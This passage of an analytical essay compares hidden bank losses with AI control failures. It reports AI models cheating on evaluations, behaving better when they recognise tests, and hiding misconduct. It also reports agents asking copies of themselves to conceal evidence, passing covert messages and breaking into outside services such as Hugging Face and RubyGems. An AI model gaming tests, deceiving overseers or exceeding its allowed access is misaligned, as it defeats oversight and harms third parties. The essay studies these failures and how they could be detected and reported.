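A simplified case shows how one set of transcripts can do this. Suppose a model honestly completes every task of up to ten hours and cheats successfully on every longer one. If cheating counts as failure, its horizon is about ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the model never fails, so its horizon is limited only by the length of the longest task in the test. If the tester discards the cheated tasks, no data remain on what the model can do beyond ten hours. METR had much the same problem when it left out the cheating, which removed its data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of that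 interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, on the strict count, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. On the lenient count, GPT-5.6 Sol is nominally far ahead of both. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI.

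The thrift industry's net worth in 1982 also depended on the accounting method. It was positive under the supervisor's rules and far below zero at estimated market value. But an accountant can reconcile the two figures by adjustments such as removing goodwill and other intangible assets and revaluing the mortgages. If anybody doubts the result, a thrift can put some of its loans up for sale. METR, to its credit, published all three of its counts, but nothing equivalent to a sale would show which one is right.

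None of the three figures measures control. METR focused on what the model could do because it thinks the risk of catastrophe depends more on the limits of current models' abilities than on their inclinations. Cheating interferes with that measurement, but it is the main result for someone who wants to know whether a model stays within the limits set for it, and the number of hours is irrelevant to that question. Even the rate of cheating is hard to interpret, because METR believes it also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

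### A loan does not notice the examiner

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught its model misbehaving and concealing the fact, and had told METR. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

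The reassurance seems weaker than METR makes it, because catching clumsy misconduct doesn't show that a company would catch careful misconduct. METR also reports that in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR's warning about cleaner records is sound, though, and points to the greatest difference between an AI record and a ledger. When a bank's recorded losses fall, an examiner can look at the loans again, and doing so doesn't change them. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better until the test ends.

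Suppose a model breaks its limits in 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will record a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises 99 in 100, they will record 0.02%, although the model is no safer in the second case. The testers could correct their figure if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but their evidence on that comes largely from the model's own behaviour and written reasoning.

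In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published early evidence that this matters. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, such as hiding relevant information from users, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers also found that models broke the rules less often when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

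OpenAI has long since replaced o3, but the problem has grown. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. It warns that testers could miss dangerous abilities as a result. In June 2026 METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and described the model's situational awareness as substantial. A supervisor would need to know how much this lowers the recorded rate of misconduct, but neither source estimates it.

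An examiner who distrusted a thrift manager could check a loan independently by visiting the half-empty building it had paid for. With an AI model, the examiner is inspecting the same thing that might be deceiving them. A defender of the bank comparison could reply that thrift managers also behaved better when an examiner was due. They did have every reason to, and a loan file could be as misleading as any transcript, but the examiner did not have to rely on either the manager or the file.

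Developers can get around part of this by checking what models do in ordinary work instead of in tests. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of the model with revealing several incidents. But a model may learn to evade this kind of monitoring too. METR thinks an outside evaluator cannot rule this out with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. By contrast, Kane and Yu needed only the thrifts' filed reports and some market prices.

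### What the law treats as an incident

Accounting rules determine which events a bank must record. The closest equivalent for AI is the legal definition of a reportable incident, because developers don't have to tell a regulator about failures that fall outside it.

California has the best-known American definition, in a 2025 law usually known as SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena note that laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. It has four categories:

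1. theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to death or injury;
2. loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury;
3. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn of damage;
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

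The first three categories apply only after someone has been harmed. A banking rule on the same pattern would have a thrift record a bad loan only after a depositor had lost money. The software system that quietly widens its own access permissions and keeps doing excellent work has hurt nobody, so only the deception category could apply. The developer would have to decide that the system had deceived it and that a catastrophe was now materially more likely. A developer that honestly regarded the matter as a bug would not have to report it.

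Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because a regulator often needs more information to tell whether an incident points to a greater risk, and reports are meant to supply it. They would have developers report security failures and unexpected abilities in dangerous fields before anyone is harmed. They think the law can cover many more kinds of incident where reporting requires little of developers.

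SB 53 requires very little information in incident reports. LawAI, in separate recommendations to California, lists the required contents as the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. The public sees only an annual summary, which is not enough to check a company's account of itself. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company that assesses less thoroughly has less to send. LawAI therefore wants the law to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a developer cannot avoid reporting them by not looking.

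The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty, but its definition has similar problems. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

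LawAI finds a more basic fault, which is that the drafters wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damages only data may not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both try to fix this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

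It is also less clear when the Act applies than when a bank must record a loan. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported in September 2026 that lawmakers and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Commission said that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would consider each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

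California has moved further towards changing its definition. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). LawAI proposed that developers report events that anyone could observe, even if they cause no harm. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. Under LawAI's proposal, the widened permissions would count from the first day if somebody noticed them.

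Two of LawAI's other proposals would make the records more like a ledger that outsiders could check. The first would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years, and would let the state demand records and testimony and bring in experts to examine the systems involved. The second would extend reporting to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI expects models below that threshold to surpass today's best models soon.

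A definition that includes every circumvented control will produce many reports of trivial breaches, and the number of reports will not measure how much control a developer has. A company with good monitoring may file 200 reports while a careless one files five. Thrift reporting did not reward carelessness in this way, because a thrift had to list all its loans, not only the ones it had found to be bad. The duty to maintain detection procedures would help, but a regulator would still have to judge whether a company filed few reports because it had few breaches or because it missed them.

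Independent checks could make that judgement easier. California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems, and the governor ordered agencies to speed up both. The recommendations that followed on 18 November would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace of how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

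These were still proposals at the time of that announcement, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the proposals would also cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would speed up reports of failures that a developer has already accepted as incidents, but it would not affect failures that the developer has filed as bugs.

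## Whether market prices could reveal an AI control failure

A developer that files a control failure as a bug keeps it out of the regulator's reports. But investors, lenders and insurers can form their own opinion of the company, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Outsiders might therefore learn of a failure that the company has not admitted from a fall in its share price or a rise in its insurance premiums. Banks are a good test because economists have compared the prices investors set for weak banks with what examiners and accounts later showed.

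### What depositors and lenders noticed

Insured savers had little reason to study a thrift's accounts or withdraw their money, and Brumbaugh and Carron report that insured deposits made up 96% of the industry's liabilities. Uninsured creditors had little more reason to study the accounts, because the FSLIC had repaid them in full when it closed a thrift. In 1980 only a fifth of thrifts had shareholders, so the rest had no share price to watch.

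But the guarantee's value depended on the guarantor. *Repudiation Risk and Restitution Costs* (Cook and Spellman, 1994) studies the extra interest on insured certificates of deposit, which are savings that a customer agrees to leave for a fixed period. It argues that insured savers still faced two dangers: the government might not honour the guarantee, or getting the money back might be slow and costly. In the years before the FSLIC collapsed, savers demanded extra interest for the risk on these supposedly safe deposits. If a saver put $100,000 into a six-month certificate with an annual rate half a percentage point higher than usual, she would earn an extra $250, which is fair compensation for a 1-in-40 chance of losing $10,000.

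Savers also reacted to trouble elsewhere. Cooperman and colleagues (1992), in *The 1985 Ohio Thrift Crisis, the FSLIC's Solvency, and Rate Contagion*, studied six-month certificates of deposit from federally insured Ohio banks and thrifts during the state's 1985 deposit insurance crisis. After allowing for changes in market rates, they found that the extra interest on these certificates jumped in the first week of the crisis and stayed up for about seven weeks. But the crisis was already public by then, so the jump is poor evidence that savers could spot hidden losses.

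Competition made deposit rates an even weaker sign of insolvency. Weak thrifts offered high rates to attract deposits, and sound ones had to raise theirs or lose customers. If an insolvent thrift pays 9% and its sound neighbour moves from 8% to 8.8%, the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.2, although the first thrift is still just as insolvent.

Deposit insurance did not cover foreign banks' loans to Japanese banks, and from 1995 foreign banks charged Japanese banks more than they charged American or European ones. This "Japan premium" reached roughly half a percentage point late in 1995 and about a full point at the end of 1997. The foreign banks had a lot to lose, yet the premium appeared only after some Japanese lenders had failed, years after property prices began to fall.

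Peek and Rosengren (2001), in *Determinants of the Japan Premium*, compared movements in the premium with bank failures, official announcements and government action. They found that the premium fell when the government took concrete steps, such as putting money into the banks, but announcements alone had little effect. The premium therefore depended partly on whether lenders expected a rescue. Because it was an average across Japanese banks, it also could not show which of them were insolvent.

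### What shareholders noticed

In 1991 Simons and Cross, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tested whether shareholders spotted trouble before examiners did. They studied 22 listed companies whose main bank had received one of the two worst examination ratings between 1981 and 1987. For each company, they used a year of weekly returns to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. They measured how far the shares strayed from that pattern over the following year, up to the examination.

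By the week of the examination, the average company was about 9% behind predictions. But the companies varied so much that this could easily have been chance. The t-statistic was −0.31, and researchers usually look for something near −2. Ten of the 22 companies had generally done better than predicted. Fifteen healthy banks in a control group also split about evenly between doing better and doing worse.

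Simons and Cross conclude that even the banks' managers did not know how bad their loans were. They looked at trading by insiders at the 12 companies whose shares lagged, in the six months before the examination. Insiders were clearly buying at six companies and clearly selling at three, and only one of those sellers was an officer. Laws against insider trading would discourage managers from selling on bad news, but they don't explain the buying.

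Over a longer period, share prices look more informative. Curry, Elmer and Fissel (2004), in *Can the Equity Markets Help Predict Bank Failures?*, studied listed banks and thrifts that failed between 1989 and 1995. Their average share price fell from $10.64 four years before failure to less than $1 in the last quarter. However, all of these institutions were already known to have failed, whereas an investor watching a share price fall doesn't know whether the bank will fail.

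Curry and colleagues matched 86 failed institutions with healthy ones of similar size and tried to predict a year in advance which would fail. On data not used to build it, a model using only financial reports correctly identified 94% of the failures. Adding share prices raised this to 95%, or from 29.13 to 29.46 institutions in the average trial, which was not statistically significant. They still think adding share prices is worthwhile, because the average failure in their study cost the insurer $220.3m, so catching even one more would pay for it.

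The gain may have been small partly because investors were reading the same reports. AI developers publish nothing comparable, so a reliable share price would be more useful for assessing a developer than a bank, but investors have much less information on which to base it. Investors in banks also learned from examiners. Berger and Davies, cited by Curry and colleagues, found that share prices anticipated improvements in banks' ratings but followed downgrades. If examiners have to uncover bad news before investors can react to it, share prices are a poor substitute for examiners.

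Shares in an insolvent firm can also have a high price, because shareholders can lose only what they have put in and any chance of recovery gives the shares some value. At the end of March 1985, about a month before the Bank Board took control of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan, investors valued its shares at $19.2m, although its book net worth was −$58.1m (Thomson 1987, *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*). For example, shares with a 10% chance of being worth $192m and a 90% chance of being worth nothing would be valued at $19.2m, whether the shortfall in the bad case was $58m or the $540m it had reached by June 1986.

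Investors look more perceptive in Thomson's wider sample of 43 listed thrifts from 1984 to 1986, where they evidently saw through some of the accounting. He estimated that a dollar of book net worth added between 40 and 82 cents to the market value of the shares. The figure tended to rise as interest rates fell, which makes sense if investors were marking down old mortgages that the books still carried at full value. But Thomson attributes part of the shares' remaining value to the FSLIC's guarantee and its willingness to leave insolvent thrifts open, so the prices also reflected expectations of forbearance.

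The Bank Board had plenty of warning even without share prices. *Failure and Failure Resolution in the US Thrift and Banking Industries* (Gupta and Misra, 1999) cites an estimate that the thrifts the Board dealt with between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent under ordinary accounting rules for an average of 17 months. A better price signal would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to act on it.

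### Who stands to lose from an AI control failure

A market price can reveal a hidden AI control failure only if someone expects to lose money from it, knows enough to suspect it, and can trade. The obvious candidates are the developer's investors and insurers.

The Hugging Face incidents of July 2026 do not seem to have alarmed investors. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). That was 64% above its March valuation of $852bn. The $1.4 trillion was an asking price in an unfinished negotiation, which is weaker evidence than a completed sale, but OpenAI evidently did not expect the incidents to scare investors away.

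Investors may have considered the risk of further control failures and thought it small, since OpenAI had found and disclosed the problem and the damage was limited. The valuation would then be mildly reassuring, but only to the extent that investors were well informed.

Alternatively, investors may have thought the risk large but expected growing revenue to outweigh it. Perhaps they would have valued OpenAI at $1.6 trillion if the agents had stayed within their limits. The incidents would then have cost OpenAI $200bn of value, even though its valuation rose. Some investors may even have taken the attack as evidence of how capable the models were.

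Investors may also care about the risk only up to the amount they could lose themselves. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a control failure that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200bn. But if the failure would destroy a company worth $1.4 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is only $14bn. The share price could reflect that loss perfectly and still leave out 93% of the expected harm.

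The valuation cannot show which of the first two readings is right. Simons and Cross's method might help, since it would compare a developer's shares with the market before and after each disclosure, but it needs frequent trading. A private funding round gives only one price every few months, and an outsider who suspects a failure has no easy way to bet against a private company. A stock-market listing would fix both problems, but limited liability would still leave a gap between shareholders' losses and everyone else's, however well informed investors were. An investor who owns shares across the whole economy, such as a large pension fund, would bear more of the damage, but would still have trouble learning about a failure inside one laboratory.

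Insurers have a better reason to investigate, because they take on losses that a developer or its customers would otherwise bear. They can ask for records before offering a policy and raise the price if they dislike what they find. But they can also refuse to cover a risk. *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions.

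An exclusion is a crude signal because the insurer might think AI failures are likely, have no idea how likely they are, or worry that too many claims could arrive together. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1m loss. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100m a year with little variation. If they all use the same AI system and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10bn in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is the same in both cases, but an insurer with $2bn of capital could cover the claims only if the losses were independent.

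### A contract that pays nobody

Even a well-informed trader who is free to trade has little reason to bet on the worst failures. A contract might pay $100 if an AI system causes a catastrophe from which civilisation does not recover. If the catastrophe comes, nobody will be left to pay the $100 or spend it, so even a buyer who is certain it will happen should pay nothing for the contract. The price will be close to zero whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in two.

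Less complete catastrophes have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster, but only a 5% chance that the courts and banks would afterwards work well enough for her to collect. The contract is worth 10% × 5% × $100, or 50 cents. It would also be worth 50 cents if the chance of disaster were 0.5% and she were certain to collect. Someone who sees only the price cannot distinguish a serious danger with unreliable payment from a remote danger with reliable payment. (Money might also be worth more or less to her after a disaster, which makes the price harder still to interpret.)

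A contract could instead pay out on an earlier event, such as an independent panel finding that a developer has lost control of a system, so that traders would be paid while they could still use the money. But if the developer can hide a failure from the panel, a trader who correctly bets that it has happened loses her money. The price would therefore reflect the chance that the panel will recognise a failure, which may be much lower than the chance that one has occurred.

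### Looking for the risk in interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, propose a way around this. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them much richer, because they will have plenty of money later anyway. Either belief, if enough people held it, should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A simple version of the relationship is:

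r ≈ ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 1.5% and h is zero, then r is 2.5%. If h is 2% instead, r is 4.5%.

Someone who expects the world to end can profit from that belief without having to be paid afterwards. She can borrow today, spend the money and never repay it. She can also bet against long-term bonds, which is profitable if other people come to share her fears in time. If real rates rise from 2% to 3%, a 30-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 25% of its value, and anyone who bet against it can collect immediately.

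Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the growth part of the argument with data from several countries, where higher growth forecasts go with higher long-term real interest rates. The extinction part rests more on theory. When they first made the argument in 2023, they concluded from low real rates that markets did not expect AI to transform or end the world within the next few decades.

There are several objections to that inference. The market may be wrong, because few bond traders have studied the question and those who have may not control enough money to move rates. People who expect extinction may also not borrow much to spend, because banks lend against income and property, and a rich person who already buys whatever he wants gains little from spending more. The bet against bonds avoids these limits, but it fails if the catastrophe arrives before other investors become worried.

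Rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing and heavy investment in data centres. Even a clear rise due to AI would not show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster. In the example above, raising growth from 1.5% to 3.5% has the same effect on r as a 2% chance of extinction. An interest rate also reflects the average beliefs of investors across the economy, who would have nothing new to react to if one company lost control of a system and kept it quiet.

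The argument can therefore be used to check what investors expect from AI in general, but not to detect a particular failure. The rate could be low even if one developer did not have its systems under control, and a high rate would not identify which developer that was.

### Failures with someone to pay

Smaller failures avoid the payout problem. If an AI agent deletes a firm's accounts, the firm still exists, its loss has a price, and it can claim on a policy or sue. Insurers have begun to sell such cover. In 2025 the Financial Times described a policy from the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for firms that face legal claims because an AI tool performed badly. It pays out if the tool does worse than the insurer originally expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls to 85% from the 95% it had when the firm bought the policy.

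With enough policies, premiums could become informative. Suppose an insurer covers 200 firms against unauthorised acts by AI agents and receives three claims in a year, averaging $2m. It needs $30,000 from each firm to cover them. If there are six claims the next year, it needs $60,000. If one developer's customers account for most of the claims, the insurer can charge them more than other developers' customers, and anyone who asks for a quote can see the difference.

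Insurance premiums would still reflect only failures that someone had noticed and claimed for, but they could give some warning of worse failures if both have the same cause. An agent that ignores limits on a customer's computers may also ignore them on its developer's computers, where there is no customer to complain. But premiums could also fall, as the incident count does in Karnofsky's story, because the developer has trained out only the misconduct that customers notice.

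## What forces a hidden failure into the open

Hundreds of thrifts were insolvent for years and still paid every saver who asked for their money. This complicates the argument that withdrawals will eventually expose a bank's hidden losses. People tend to assume they will because a bank's debts fall due whatever investors and insurers believe, whereas prices depend on those beliefs.

### How insurance suspended the cash test

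The imaginary thrift pays 11% on its $95m of deposits, so it owes $10.45m in interest over the year. It collects about $8.06m from its borrowers. If every saver withdraws her interest in cash, which is the hardest case for the thrift, it is about $2.39m short before paying wages and rent.

It can cover the gap by taking in $2.39m of new deposits. It then owes $97.39m, so the next year's interest is higher and the gap grows to $2.65m. If D is what the thrift owes its savers at the start of a year, in millions of dollars, then at the end of the year it owes:

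1.11 × D − 8.06

After five years this comes to about $110m, and after ten years to about $135m. In the tenth year the thrift needs $6.1m of new money to pay its interest. But it has never missed a payment, and it can continue operating as long as savers keep depositing more.

Without insurance, savers would soon stop keeping their money in an insolvent thrift. If market rates are 13%, selling all the thrift's mortgages would raise $60.4m, which is enough to repay the first 64% of the deposits and none of the rest. A saver who suspects this should withdraw at once, even if she thinks the thrift may recover, because waiting earns her only a little interest and she could lose her whole deposit. With insurance, the FSLIC repays the savers the thrift can't, so nobody needs to withdraw first. New savers may even prefer an insolvent thrift, since weak thrifts offered higher rates.

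The cash test therefore measures whether anyone will keep lending to a bank, not whether the bank is solvent. A solvent bank can also fail the test, because even a thrift with excellent 30-year loans cannot pay all its savers on the same afternoon.

### What ended the waiting

In 1985 about 70 thrifts in Ohio had no federal insurance and relied on a private fund that held roughly $130m. On 4 March a Florida bond dealer, E.S.M. Government Securities, collapsed, and one of these thrifts, Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, stood to lose about $150m. Savers could see that the loss was bigger than the fund, and they queued to withdraw their money. Home State closed within the week, and the queues spread to other thrifts that shared the fund. On 15 March the governor, Richard Celeste, closed every thrift that relied on it.

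That took eleven days. At the end of the same year, by Kane and Yu's estimate, more than a thousand federally insured thrifts were insolvent, and most of them were still open. The comparison is imperfect because Home State's loss was sudden and public, while the other thrifts' losses had built up slowly. But the size of the loss seems to have mattered less than whether savers doubted the guarantee. The run also shut thrifts that had lost nothing at E.S.M. Ohio then made thrifts obtain federal insurance before they could fully reopen, which protected their savers but also removed the threat of the kind of run that had closed Home State.

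For federally insured thrifts, the cash test passed to the insurer. The FSLIC was insolvent by the end of 1986, but it too could put off paying. In 1988 it dealt with about 200 failed thrifts, largely by giving their buyers promissory notes and guarantees instead of cash. This resembles the imaginary thrift paying old savers with new savers' money. The value of the notes depended on the expectation that Congress would back them, and by then savers were asking for extra interest on insured deposits. President George H. W. Bush proposed a rescue in February 1989, and in August Congress passed a law that provided an initial $50bn. The thrifts and then their insurer had run out of money, but the Treasury had not, so the last step was a political decision that Congress could have taken years earlier or put off again.

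Japan's crisis of November 1997 began when Sanyo Securities, a broker, failed on the 3rd without repaying a small overnight loan of about ¥1bn from another financial firm. Banks that had routinely lent to each other overnight now hesitated to do so. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank could not replace the loans that came due each day, and it failed on the 17th. A week later Yamaichi Securities announced that it would close, having admitted to about ¥260bn of losses it had kept off its books. A lender who has made a ten-year loan can do little if he becomes suspicious in the second year, but an overnight lender can refuse to renew the next morning. The cash test is therefore strict only where a bank depends on people who can leave quickly and who expect to lose money if they stay.

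In 2002, by contrast, a supervisor forced recognition when no run was under way. The government had put public money into the big Japanese banks, and they could pay everyone they owed. The new supervisor, the Financial Services Agency, inspected loans to 149 large borrowers whose share prices, credit ratings or results had worsened. In April 2002 it announced that about half of them belonged in a worse category than the banks had given them. In October a new minister, Heizo Takenaka, ordered stricter valuations and told the major banks to halve the bad-loan share of their lending by March 2005, which they did. Prices did help in this case, because the Agency had the power to act and used them to choose which loans to inspect. No creditor forced it to act, but its inspectors had loan files they could re-examine.

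The fastest case is Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022 its bonds were worth about $15bn less than their book value, against shareholders' equity of about $16bn, as its published accounts showed. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. Customers nevertheless stayed until 8 March 2023, when the bank announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at a $1.8bn loss and needed new capital. They withdrew $42bn the next day and asked for another $100bn the morning after, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums made up about four fifths of its deposits.

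The run forced recognition of the loss within two days, but it began months after the loss had been recorded. Even uninsured customers, who had a great deal to lose and could see the figures, did not act until the bank drew attention to its own trouble. On 12 March the government promised to protect all the bank's deposits, including those that were uninsured.

### A rule that does not wait for the cash to run out

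Congress meant the 1991 banking act to stop supervisors from waiting for a run. Its system of "prompt corrective action" sorts banks into five classes by their capital and requires certain steps for each of the lower classes. An undercapitalised bank, for example, must submit a plan to restore its capital. If a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, the supervisor normally has 90 days to close it or place it under an official manager, unless the supervisor can justify another course.

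The rule would close the imaginary thrift four months earlier than the old practice of waiting for book net worth to reach zero. With capital of 5%, the thrift counts as "well capitalised" on the simplest of the rule's ratios, although it is $34.6m short at market value. At 11%, it loses $3.45m a year before expenses, so it reaches the 2% line after about ten months. It closes after the rule's further 90 days, at about thirteen months, compared with seventeen under the old practice. When the rule closes it, the shortfall at market value is about $37m.

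The rule limits a supervisor's freedom to wait, but book value still determines when its deadlines start. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008 and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those at banks that failed without going through it. Silicon Valley Bank never entered the process because its bond losses did not count against its regulatory capital, so it was officially well capitalised when the run began.

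Regulators told the auditors that the rule still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and that it may have prevented some failures, which would not appear in the figures. The rule also makes a decision to wait visible, because a supervisor has to give reasons for it. But a trigger can't fire until the measurement it depends on changes, and a bank's capital is slow to reflect its health.

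### How the AI incidents of 2026 came out

A missed payment can expose an insolvent bank, but no payment is due when an AI system breaks its limits. The incidents that became public in 2026 are the best available evidence of what exposes AI control failures instead.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August on the break-in at Hugging Face gives the fullest chronology. OpenAI was describing its own conduct, but it included decisions that reflect poorly on the company. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal software service and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking abilities. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

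Late on 4 July the agents' activity brought the internal service down. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and repaired it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced a security incident on the 16th. On the 17th OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

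Another internal alert came on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

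Detection therefore came around 26 May and recognition on 20 July, 55 days later. Recognition could arguably be dated to 5 July, when OpenAI acted on clear evidence of a compromise, but the staff seem to have treated it as a fault in a service. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the importance of the agents' messages. An alert about what the agents were doing had not stopped the test in June, whereas an outage led responders to take the service down. The outage prompted action, as a missed payment would, but only because the agents happened to overload something that people needed.

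OpenAI's own alert on 19 July started the final investigation, so Hugging Face did not force OpenAI to look. But Hugging Face held records that OpenAI could not have produced alone, and comparing them with OpenAI's established whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face also went public first. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have disclosed, or when, if the break-in had reached only its own machines.

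Outsiders mattered much more in the case of the German wiki. OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, into another message board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, dates their first successful edit to 24 May and the end of the activity to 22 June. He points out that the site received visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 and 22 June, and infers that the company knew about the activity. The timing makes this inference reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the addresses do not show who visited or what they understood.

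A moderator at the wiki began deleting the pages in June, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The activity did not become public until two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found it in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters reported it on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. Company officials had known for weeks, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

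Questions from politicians had not been enough to expose the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not mention the wiki. In both accounts, Congress learned about the wiki from the press.

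OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki with the European Commission. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report arrived. Nolan gives the legal deadline as 15 days, or two for the most serious incidents. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* attributes the specific limits to the voluntary code of practice rather than the law. The code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach. In August the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, but to fine a provider for late reporting, it must show that the duty to report applied.

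An attack on RubyGems, a community-run library of software for the programming language Ruby, began on 11 May, and the library closed new registrations for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. A member of the library's security team announced the attack publicly on 12 May. Four months later, Von Arx and two colleagues traced it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed their finding.

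The researchers say that OpenAI had not told RubyGems before then. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it found the attack and chose not to contact RubyGems. The dates fit both, but the difference matters for the comparison with thrifts, because only in the second case would OpenAI have declined to recognise a known loss.

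Other cases became public after one company's disclosure put pressure on the others. Anthropic announced the results of its transcript search on 30 July, and the tests in question dated back to April. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late September, Mills (2026) listed a breach of an Australian government website in *Scoop* among a series of new disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

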